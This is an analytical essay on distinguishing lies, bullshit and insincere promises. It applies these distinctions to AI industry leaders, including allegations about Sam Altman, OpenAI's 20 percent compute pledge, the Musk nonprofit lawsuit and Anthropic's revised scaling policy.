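The strongest sign is that a speaker gives different audiences incompatible accounts. Suppose the head of the imaginary AI company tells a reporter that people watch every test, and in the same week tells investors that the company has saved money because nobody needs to watch the tests any more. Each statement would please its audience, but she may still have an innocent explanation. She might have meant different tests, simplified for a reporter who had only a minute, or changed her mind between the two conversations. Dates help check the last explanation,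 because a change of mind usually has a cause she can point to, such as a new test result.

A second sign is a claim that stays the same when the evidence changes. If an executive called her company's testing "robust" before its AI agents escaped and still calls it that a week later, her choice of word probably never depended on the evidence. But a single bad result may not be enough to overturn a well-supported view, and honest people disagree about how much it should count. She may also be repeating the word because cautious lawyers want her to keep to wording they have approved.

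A speaker may also show no sign of having checked her claim. Outsiders easily misjudge this, because much checking happens in conversations and confidential emails they never see. A chief executive may also reasonably rely on a head of testing who has always been right. Her answer when someone asks how she knows is better evidence, since a person who has checked can usually name her source.

Finally, she may leave a false statement uncorrected after learning that it was false. Her silence is weaker evidence if she is facing a lawsuit and her lawyers have told her not to comment, or if the facts are still too uncertain for her to know what the correction should be.

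A liar may show all four signs, but he has to keep his story consistent, so his false statements tend to fit together and protect a particular secret. A bullshitter's statements may contradict each other simply because she made them to different people.

Selected examples can also mislead. Even an honest person who speaks in public every week for ten years will give a determined critic plenty of bad examples. A fair critic would also count the times the speaker said "I don't know", gave people unwelcome news, or corrected herself before anyone complained.

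### When people bullshit

The setting in which someone speaks is also evidence. In *Antecedents of bullshitting* (2018), the psychologist John Petrocelli reported two experiments on the conditions that encourage bullshit. In the first, participants were asked to explain why a man called Jim had dropped out of a city council election. Petrocelli varied how much they knew about Jim, whether they felt obliged to give an opinion, and how much they thought their readers knew. The participants then rated how much they had cared about evidence when answering. In the second, people gave their views on social issues, and some expected to have to defend those views.

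Petrocelli found that people bullshit more when they feel obliged to talk about something they know little about, and when they expect listeners to let it pass rather than challenge them. Jarrett (2018) gives the example of a gym instructor who announced, just after a royal wedding, that no other country comes close to Britain at big occasions. The instructor probably had no evidence for this, and probably felt he ought to have an opinion.

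Heads of AI companies often meet both conditions, because interviewers expect them to have a view on everything AI might affect, and a friendly podcast host is unlikely to ask how they know. That is a reason to give their answers in such interviews less weight than what they tell an audience that could tell if they were bullshitting, but it does not show that any particular answer was bullshit. Petrocelli could ask his participants how much they had cared about evidence, and they had less reason than an executive to hide it.

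*The Bullshitting Frequency Scale* (Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang, 2020) presents a questionnaire that separates two kinds of bullshitting by motive. Persuasive bullshitters want to impress people or win them over, like Louise with her umbrellas. Evasive bullshitters want to avoid a direct answer that might embarrass or hurt someone, like Carson's politician when asked about the Supreme Court. People who reported more bullshitting tended to score lower on honesty, sincerity, cognitive ability and open-mindedness. The study also found that the questionnaire measured something distinct from lying, which gives some support to Frankfurt's distinction between the two.

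*New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports later work by Littrell's team, in which people who often bullshit to persuade were also more likely to fall for fake news and for nonsense that sounds scientific or profound. Some of them may therefore sincerely believe the impressive things they repeat. These correlations rest largely on self-reports and cannot identify an individual bullshitter, but they are a reason not to assume that a persuasive speaker recognizes when her own claims are nonsense.

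### The board's complaint about Sam Altman

Of the records to which these signs can be applied, Sam Altman's is the best documented. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors removed him as chief executive. They wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

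A chief executive can fail to be candid without lying or bullshitting, by leaving things out. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review.

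After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and, according to the summary OpenAI published, concluded that the November announcement had accurately given the old board's reasons. In other words, it found that the directors really had lost trust in Altman, but did not say whether they were right to. WilmerHale also found that they had acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

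### Speaking for other people

Farrow and Marantz drew on memos and notes by two of OpenAI's former leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. They described these papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", in words that Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes, and found no smoking gun in them. But several allegations against Altman, in their article and elsewhere, follow one pattern. He tells someone that a third person has said or agreed to something, and the third person turns out not to have done so:

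- In the winter of 2022 he told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal.
- He told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Murati testified that she did not think he was telling the truth, as Futurism reported.
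- He told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had said they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied it. Someone briefed on the exchange told the New Yorker that Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

Toner accused Altman of "putting words in other people's mouths" to steer his colleagues, according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). Allegations of this kind are easier to check than most, because an investigator can ask the person whose words were reported. They may also have an innocent explanation, since people often give a chief executive vague answers, and an optimistic executive may hear "That could work" as "yes".

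The New Yorker reported that Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham's own account, in posts reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), is narrower. While Altman ran the firm, he told Graham that all the partners were happy. When a partner later said that some had not been, Graham replied that Altman had been either out of touch or lying. Graham now says that Altman's successor told him the same thing and was also wrong, because nobody running the firm "wants to admit or even see" that the partners are unhappy. If Graham is right, Altman may have been deceiving himself.

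### Claims that outlasted the evidence

Amodei's notes contain an alleged case of a speaker sticking to a claim despite evidence against it. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI. In 2019 Amodei asked Altman to protect that promise in a deal with Microsoft, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found a provision that allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him, and eventually made another colleague confirm it to him. Altman told the New Yorker that he does not remember this.

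In the summer of 2017, Altman reportedly warned U.S. intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at other meetings and promised to send one official evidence, but never did. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. "I've heard things" is a fairly honest description of weak evidence, but weak evidence was a reason to call the project a rumor, especially when he was using it to ask for money.

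The remaining sign is contradictory statements. In recorded testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati said she was concerned that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

The accusers did not always check their facts either. In 2023 Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified in October 2025 that most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from Murati (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). In the memo Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of a safety review, but he had never asked Kwon. He admitted he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He had believed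 Murati, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He was careless about some of his evidence, though nothing suggests he was indifferent to the truth. When asked whether later facts had changed his view, he said no.

### Altman's answers in court

When Altman testified on May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) and OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) quote his reply as "I believe so", while The Mendocino Voice has "I think so". According to The Ringer, which gives the fullest account, he changed his answer to "yes" when Molo pressed him.

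Molo then asked whether he always told the truth. Altman said he believed he was a truthful person, then said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not told the truth. OPB's wording differs slightly but has the same meaning. This admission is weak evidence that he does not care about truth, because a witness who claimed never to have lied would be harder to believe.

His answer about business is more revealing. When Molo asked whether he had misled people with whom he did business, Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", which describes his character but does not answer the question. He said "I do not think so" only when Molo repeated the question. On Littrell's distinction, the first answer could be evasive bullshit, or it could be the caution of a witness who knows that his opponent will use any careless word against him.

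Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator. He may have been simplifying, if he took "equity" to mean shares of his own. But the senators wanted to know whether he stood to gain from OpenAI's success, and a speaker who cared whether they got the right answer would have mentioned the indirect interest.

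Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco reported in *Are you completely trustworthy?* that Altman, testifying about his dismissal, said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed "misunderstandings". He was denying that he lied, which does not rule out bullshit, because a bullshitter need not be trying to deceive anyone about the facts.

Altman's defenders can point out that some of his critics still wanted him in charge. Murati wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the board to justify the firing, and Sutskever soon voted to bring him back. However, Murati feared that the company would fall apart, so her support is better evidence of his importance to OpenAI than of his honesty. Several of his accusers also have competing interests, since Musk, Amodei, Sutskever and Murati have all founded rival AI companies. thezvi, who is otherwise scathing about Altman, finds Altman's account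 of the quarrel with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

As the trial began, Graham wrote that Altman is "not qualitatively different" from other powerful people in Silicon Valley, and that he doesn't think Altman is less honest than Musk. Daring Fireball points out that Graham has conspicuously not said that Altman is honest.

### Lying, bullshit or pleasing people?

An OpenAI board member told the New Yorker that Altman is "unconstrained by truth", then described a strong desire to please people in each interaction and "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for what may follow from deceiving someone. The first phrase resembles Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, pays no attention to what is true. But a person who deceives others without worrying about the consequences may be an ordinary liar who feels unusually little guilt.

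Wanting to please people can lead to any of several faults. Someone who tells a colleague what she wants to hear is lying if he thinks it is false, and bullshitting if he does not care whether it is true. He may also talk himself into believing it for as long as the conversation lasts. Altman has come close to admitting this motive. According to The Decoder, he wrote in a blog post after the New Yorker article that being "conflict-averse" had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". He also admitted mishandling the conflict with the old board.

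How easily a speaker could have known the truth helps distinguish these faults. Altman would ordinarily have known whether the lawyers had told him that a model could skip review, so if his statement to Murati was false, he probably either lied or misunderstood them. He was much less likely to know what the Chinese government was doing in secret, and he had a reason to make it sound alarming. If the New Yorker's account is accurate, his claim about China is the best candidate for bullshit in his record. His denial of the merger provision could have been a lie or bullshit. He was lying if he had read the final contract and remembered the provision, but if he had not read it, he was bullshitting, because he confidently denied something he had not checked.

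Murati's complaint would be the strongest evidence of indifference to truth if the contradictory statements could be compared with their dates. Two people who ask the same question on the same day and get opposite answers have good reason to think the answer depended on who was asking. If the answers came a month apart, the speaker may have changed his mind.

Altman's failures of memory do not establish whether he cares about truth. Someone who says whatever suits the moment has little reason to remember what he said, but honest people also forget meetings from seven years ago, and a liar would have reason to claim he had forgotten them.

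The safest description of what his former colleagues allege is "telling people what they want to hear." Some of them go further and accuse him of lying, and they may be right about a few episodes. Calling him a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense requires showing that he did not care what was true, and there is little public evidence of that. Whichever description is right, a director who has to rely on his word should check it, for example by asking the lawyers whether they approved something he says they approved.

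### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics suspect that AI leaders warn of catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are. One way to test this is to look at what they said before they had those products to sell. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence would not have to be evil to kill everyone. He thought it more likely that it "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and would wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. Musk described AI as "summoning the demon" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI.

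Amodei's conduct in 2019 is better evidence than either man's public remarks. He made his safety demands before Anthropic existed and in private, where they could not impress customers. The demands also threatened to complicate a deal that his employer needed.

But people can benefit from their claims before they have a product to sell. According to the New Yorker, Altman persuaded Musk to fund OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the company to build such powerful AI. OpenAI's promise to be the responsible developer also attracted researchers, some of whom took large pay cuts. And when Altman warned about China, he also asked for billions of dollars.

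Altman's tone softened as OpenAI's products improved, although one might expect the warnings to grow louder if they were mainly advertising. In 2023, after ChatGPT had become a success, the company still wrote that superhuman AI might lead to human extinction. In a June 2025 blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", Altman predicted that "we'll all get better stuff", and compared the unsolved problem of aligning AI with human wishes to social-media algorithms that keep people scrolling. He later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, though he insisted that he still gave safety priority.

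Thezvi thinks Altman played up the risks of AI when that was useful and played them down when it was not, which would be a sign of indifference to truth over a decade. Yet thezvi also thinks, with some hesitation, that Altman stayed candid about the risks for longer than was good for business, which suggests that his warnings were not simply advertising. Altman may also have changed his mind after seeing huge numbers of people use ChatGPT without a catastrophe. This would be easier to believe if he explained which evidence persuaded him.

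The early warnings were probably sincere, since Altman and Musk published theirs when they had no AI company to promote, and Amodei pressed his somewhat to his own disadvantage. That doesn't guarantee that their current warnings are sincere. A better test is whether the speaker repeats a warning when it could cost the company money, for instance to legislators drafting a safety law. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had quietly lobbied against bills whose provisions largely matched what Altman had called for in public. He might honestly have objected to how the bills were drafted, but then he could say which clauses he would change.

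## Promises made without a settled intention to keep them

Critics can check a denial or a safety assurance against the facts at the time, but a promise is harder to judge because it concerns the future. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI. Elon Musk says its founders assured him that it would remain a nonprofit. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Critics have accused both companies of breaking their word. Even if the critics are right, it does not follow that anyone lied, because people often break promises they sincerely meant to keep.

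### What a promise implies

Someone who promises to repay a loan on Friday takes on an obligation. She also implies that she intends to pay, and unlike the obligation, this can be false. Klass and Ayres (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, explain that breaking a contract is not enough to prove promissory fraud, because the person may have intended to perform and later changed her mind. They then ask whether there can be promissory fraud without a breach, and there is a good case that there can. A borrower who never meant to repay, but does so after an unexpected inheritance, still got the loan by misrepresenting her intention.

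English judges have accepted that a person can lie about what she intends. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), a company's directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would spend it on improving the business, when they really wanted it to pay off debts. Lord Bowen held them liable, remarking that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion" (quoted by Ayres and Klass).

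In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the leading case is *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996). Lazar said that a company had persuaded him to leave his job in New York and move his family to Los Angeles by promising him secure employment, while it was planning a reorganization that would eliminate his position. The California Supreme Court let him sue. In a passage reproduced by the legal-research company Alexi, the court reasoned that a promise necessarily implies an intention to perform, so making one without that intention misrepresents a fact. The plaintiff must also prove that the promisor knew of the misrepresentation and wanted him to rely on the promise, and that he justifiably relied on it and suffered damage as a result.

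### Between a false promise and a change of mind

Suppose the head of the imaginary AI company tells a hospital that, starting next month, a person will watch every test of the model the hospital is buying. The hospital signs the contract, but by spring nobody is watching the tests run at night.

If she made the promise to get the signature and had already decided to leave the night runs unattended, she lied about her plans. The hospital could probably prove fraud if it found the evidence and had suffered a loss.

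Perhaps she had not decided whether to keep the promise. Supervisors are expensive, and she meant to think about the budget once the contract was safe. Whether she misrepresented anything then depends on how much a promise implies. In their book *Insincere Promises* (2005) and related articles, Ayres and Klass argue that a promise represents an intention to perform in many contexts but not all. In their view, industry custom or the parties' past dealings can show that a particular promise implied less, but every promise implies at least that the promisor is not planning to break it. The undecided executive meets that minimum, but she still misled the hospital, which had no reason to think she was undecided.

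Third, she may have decided to hire the supervisors only if investors gave the company more money that month, without telling the hospital about this condition. Nearly every intention has conditions, but an unspoken one is more serious when the person making the promise is unsure it will be met. A guest who promises to come to dinner intends to come unless she breaks her leg, but she takes it for granted that she won't, and buys a bottle of wine. The executive does not take the investment for granted, so she will put off hiring anyone until she hears from the investors. Meanwhile, the hospital doesn't know about the condition and has no reason to look for another supplier.

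She might also have fully intended to hire the supervisors but ignored good reason to think that she could not. The head of testing had told her that he had been advertising for months and nobody suitable had applied. Her promise was sincere, but it led the hospital to expect something unlikely. Ayres and Klass think the law should take account of this, because people deciding whether to rely on a promise want to know how likely it is to be kept. One objection is that this confuses promising with forecasting. A man who promises to help a friend move house is committing himself to turn up, and it would be insulting to offer her a 90 percent chance instead. But if he has reason to expect that he will be in surgery that day, he ought to tell her. The executive took a risk with the hospital's trust because she knew about the failed advertisements. If she had stopped the head of testing from telling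 her about them, she might have been willfully blind.

Finally, she may have meant what she said, set aside the money and hired two people, then abandoned the plan when sales collapsed. In that case she did not deceive anyone when she made the promise, though she may have wronged the hospital by breaking it. She begins to deceive the hospital if she repeats the promise after changing her mind, or lets the hospital go on believing that someone is watching.

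Since the broken promise looks the same in every version, the best evidence of her intention is what she did soon after making it. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Tuesday looks up flights and does not arrange lunch in Chicago that day. Likewise, a company that intends to watch every test should have a budget for supervisors, or at least an email about how many it needs. If there was no such preparation, that suggests she had not really decided to keep the promise, although she may just have been disorganized.

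### Bullshit promises

Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. That definition does not fit promises, which are neither true nor false, so Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, extends the idea to cover them. He starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people use words to do many things besides state facts, such as marry, warn and apologize. Easwaran suggests that each such act has a characteristic aim and a matching attitude that makes it sincere. Someone who makes a promise characteristically aims to get the listener to expect her to do something, and is sincere if she intends to do it.

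Someone who makes an earnest promise wants the listener to expect them to keep it, and intends to do so. An insincere promise, which corresponds to a lie, has the same aim, but the speaker intends not to keep it. Easwaran classes the remaining cases, which are of two kinds, as bullshit.

One way to make a promise without a settled intention to keep it is to make it without aiming to create any expectation. Suppose two former college roommates, who live in the same city but have long been out of touch, run into each other on the street. After some small talk, one says that they should meet up in the next few weeks. Neither expects this to happen, and neither is deceived. The other way is to intend neither to keep the promise nor to break it. People do this when they click "Yes" on a software license they have not read. They have promised not to use the program for various purposes, but they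 can hardly intend to obey or violate terms they don't know.

The roommates' promise is harmless because they both understand it. Easwaran departs from Frankfurt here, since Frankfurt's bullshitter has to hide what she is doing. A company's public pledge is seldom so innocent. One executive might announce a pledge mainly to look responsible, and not care whether anyone counts on it. Another might want a regulator to count on it so that he will not write a rule, even though she has not considered whether her company will carry it out. The second executive is more dangerous, because she is trying to make someone rely on an intention that she does not have.

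Neither could get out of the promise by saying she never meant it. Austin warned that if a promise were only a report of an inward act, people could escape their commitments by showing that the act never took place, which would "open a loophole to perjurers and welshers and bigamists". In his view, a person who promises without intending to perform has still promised, but has done it badly.

Easwaran also notices that one person sometimes makes a statement that someone else sincerely means. California requires businesses to post warnings about chemicals that may cause cancer. Many owners post them only to obey the law and have no opinion about the danger, but the warnings can still be useful if the state's scientists know what they are talking about. In the same way, a chief executive might sign a safety pledge without much thought, while the staff who drafted it intend to carry it out. Whether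 outsiders can rely on the pledge depends on whether those staff control the money.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company hoped to solve the problem within four years. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said that it was dedicating to this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" means computing power, mainly access to the specialized chips that train and run AI models.)

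OpenAI promised less than many readers probably thought. The phrase "to date" based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If it had secured 100 units by then, it owed the project 20, however much it bought later. If it had 1,000 units by the fourth year, those 20 would be 2 percent of the total. The announcement also did not say how much compute the project would get in any one year.

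The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more than its quarterly budget (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One source said that nobody had ever clearly told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

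Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then broke up the team, which had about 25 members. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators had asked OpenAI that summer what steps it was taking to honor its pledge to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research, and what the true percentage was if it was not doing so. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years, that it had always intended this for safety efforts across the company, and that it was still upholding the commitment. Altman repeated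 this on X on August 1, in a post that NDTV reproduces, but left out the words about compute already secured. His version therefore sounded larger than the original pledge, while letting the company spend the compute on a wider range of work.

OpenAI's reply is partly right. In its 2023 announcement, the company called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so the 20 percent did not belong to that team alone. However, the pledge was for "superintelligence alignment", and the announcement described making current models like ChatGPT safer as additional work. If OpenAI now counts that work toward the 20 percent, it has changed the promise. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading the company could still keep its original promise by providing most of the compute in the final year, though waiting that long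 would fit poorly with its goal of solving the problem by then.

What OpenAI intended in 2023 is harder to say, partly because it is unclear whose intention counts. The announcement was credited to Leike and Sutskever, who would lead the team and had good reason to want the compute. Fortune's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team the company had refused its requests, and that Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The people who wrote the pledge may therefore have been earnest about it, and those who controlled the chips less so.

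The lack of any method for calculating the 20 percent is the best evidence that the company had no settled intention to keep its promise. A company that has decided to hand over a fifth of a scarce and expensive resource would normally work out how much that is and when to deliver it. But the sources also give some support to the view that the company changed its mind. Five of them said that the team's difficulties got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence. But another said that the team had trouble getting compute from the beginning.

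OpenAI's budgets for the second half of 2023 could help to settle this. If they set aside a growing share for the team and the company cut it after November, the promise was probably sincere and OpenAI later abandoned it. If they contained no such plan, it was closer to a bullshit promise. It also served as a recruiting pitch, because the same announcement invited researchers to work on the project. Promissory fraud would require that executives had already decided in July 2023 to withhold the compute, and nothing public suggests that they had.

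### The promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit

Musk's lawsuit concerned an older and vaguer promise, but it produced much better evidence of what the people who made it were thinking. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders had realized they would need far more money than donors were likely to provide, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. The talks went badly, and on September 20, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Musk told his co-founders either to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

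Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, sent word through Shivon Zilis, an employee of Musk's, that he would like to continue with that structure. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, which cost him nearly $10 million more. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, to which it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property.

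During the lawsuit, Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes. On November 6, 2017, around the time of a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also predicted a nasty fight if they made OpenAI a for-profit, and thought that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". A few days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

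These lines look terrible out of context, and OpenAI published some of the context. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) explains that Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they commit themselves to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for a time. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and then create a for-profit without him, so they did not accept. The notes go straight from the remark about a lie to what they should tell Musk instead, which is that they have concerns and want to see how much money they can raise.

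If that is correct, Brockman's most damaging sentence shows him trying to avoid a false promise. He had grasped that promissory fraud depends on what someone intends when making the promise. Moving to a for-profit three months after a commitment would not ordinarily prove that the commitment was a lie, because people can change their minds. But they already preferred a for-profit, so they could not have explained the move as a change of mind.

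The explanation covers November better than September, when Altman and Brockman had already expressed support for the nonprofit. It also doesn't fit well with Brockman's expectation that Musk would be right to call them dishonest. OpenAI says they had openly shared their preference for a for-profit with Musk and his staff, but Brockman seems to have thought Musk did not know that they still wanted one *without him*. Brockman may have meant that the charge of dishonesty would be true if they went ahead, not that they had already been dishonest.

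Musk and OpenAI both quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted during a call that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavor. According to the notes of that call, he wanted to work out how to move from a nonprofit to a B-corp, or another kind of company, that was still "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's extracts are longer but also have gaps.

In a motion for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that there had been no promise and that the September messages were at best "expressions of present feeling", too vague to support a claim of fraud. Sutskever later testified that nobody had promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. "I remain enthusiastic" is a weak way to word a binding commitment. But Musk had just demanded a commitment, and Altman must have known that Musk might take an enthusiastic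 reply as one. A report of a present feeling can also be false, as Lord Bowen's remark about digestion implies, so if Altman was not enthusiastic, he lied whether or not he promised anything.

His enthusiasm seems to have been at least flexible. According to the November notes, he said that if Brockman and Sutskever were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should all "figure out the b-corp". Sutskever said that his preferences were not fixed and that he could be happy with either structure. According to OpenAI, the notes end with a ranked list of options: a for-profit under suitable control, a well-funded nonprofit, and quitting to start something else. These men had not decided what they were going to do. If their earlier messages amounted to a promise, it is best described as one made without a settled intention to keep it, or on the unspoken condition that donors would provide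 enough money.

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the fraud claim, citing Zilis's message and Brockman's notes, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer said the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of knowingly false assurances, while OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless. The judge had not decided who was right, because at that stage a court must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the party resisting the motion and decide only whether there is a genuine dispute for a jury to resolve. Earlier in the case, she had called it a "toss-up" whether there were legally binding promises.

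No jury decided whether the assurances were fraudulent, because on April 24, three days before jury selection, the judge granted Musk's request to drop his fraud claims in order to "streamline" the case (Fortune, 2026). Of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, two went to trial. Dropping a claim is not an admission that it was false, and Musk had practical reasons to drop these. To prove fraud, he would have had to show that he believed the assurances and justifiably relied on them. OpenAI argued that his own sworn testimony showed he had never believed them, and that he had stopped most of his funding in August 2017, a month before Altman's email. His suspicions also created a problem with the deadline. In California, a plaintiff has three years to sue for fraud after having reason to suspect it, and Musk did not sue over these assurances until 2024.

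On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had also brought his remaining claims too late. Their role was only advisory, but the judge accepted their finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the verdict as "essentially on a technicality". The trial therefore left open whether the founders made a promise and whether they meant it. Someone who suspects from the start that a promise is false may have no legal remedy, because he did not rely on it or waited too long to sue, but that does not make the person who promised any more honest.

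### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Unlike the other two promises, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a detailed written document that includes a procedure for changing it. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modeled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable faster than it could put the safeguards in place, it would pause training until it caught up.

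The company reserved the right to revise the policy, with the approval of its board and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors. It also described an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. A second version, in October 2024, added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

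In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause. The new text separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the stricter safeguards in the second group. Anthropic still expects to delay development in some circumstances, but these depend on both how great the danger is and whether the company is ahead of its competitors. In exchange, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

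Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments to make similar rules for everyone, but they had been slow to act. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and that some of the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

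The least flattering reading is that the 2023 promise had an undisclosed condition, that competitors would not get too far ahead. Anthropic's founders had long believed that others would build powerful AI whether or not they took part, so competition could not have surprised them. The emergency exception disclosed only a small part of this condition, because it covered emergencies such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, not a rival company with a better product. The 2024 version disclosed much more, but in a note that few members of the public would have read.

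There is also evidence that the promise was sincere. Anthropic built much of its safety work around the policy, and in May 2025 it applied the stricter third-level safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4 before it was certain that the policy required them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year of the first version, so the hope that others would follow was not foolish. This looks more like a real intention that the company abandoned under pressure than a promise it never meant to keep. However, Anthropic may have ignored good reasons to doubt that it could withstand a pause, and it would have been more candid to say in 2023 that it would stop unless its rivals carried on.

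### Whether a right to revise empties a promise

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can be bound only to himself, because someone who can bind himself can also release himself. Contract law similarly treats a promise to do something "if I still feel like it" as illusory, and a court will not enforce it. If Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever it became inconvenient, the commitment to pause might seem to have been illusory too.

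But courts generally treat a contract that one side can cancel on 30 days' notice as a real contract, since it binds that side for at least 30 days. A company that publishes a revisable policy likewise promises to follow the policy until it announces a change, and to make the change by the stated steps. Anthropic would have broken that promise if it had quietly ignored the safeguards while leaving the old text on its website. The promise gives outsiders some protection, because a public revision attracts criticism and forces the company to explain itself.

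A revisable promise does not protect the people relying on it when they most need it. A commitment to pause is meant to bind a company when continuing is most tempting, which is also when the company has the strongest motive to revise the commitment. Anthropic changed its policy before it ever had to pause, but it did so partly because it might be unable to meet the later requirements, which suggests that it could see the commitment beginning to bind. A company could make a revisable promise much stronger by waiting six months before any weakening takes effect, or by requiring the consent of someone outside the company who gains nothing from faster development.

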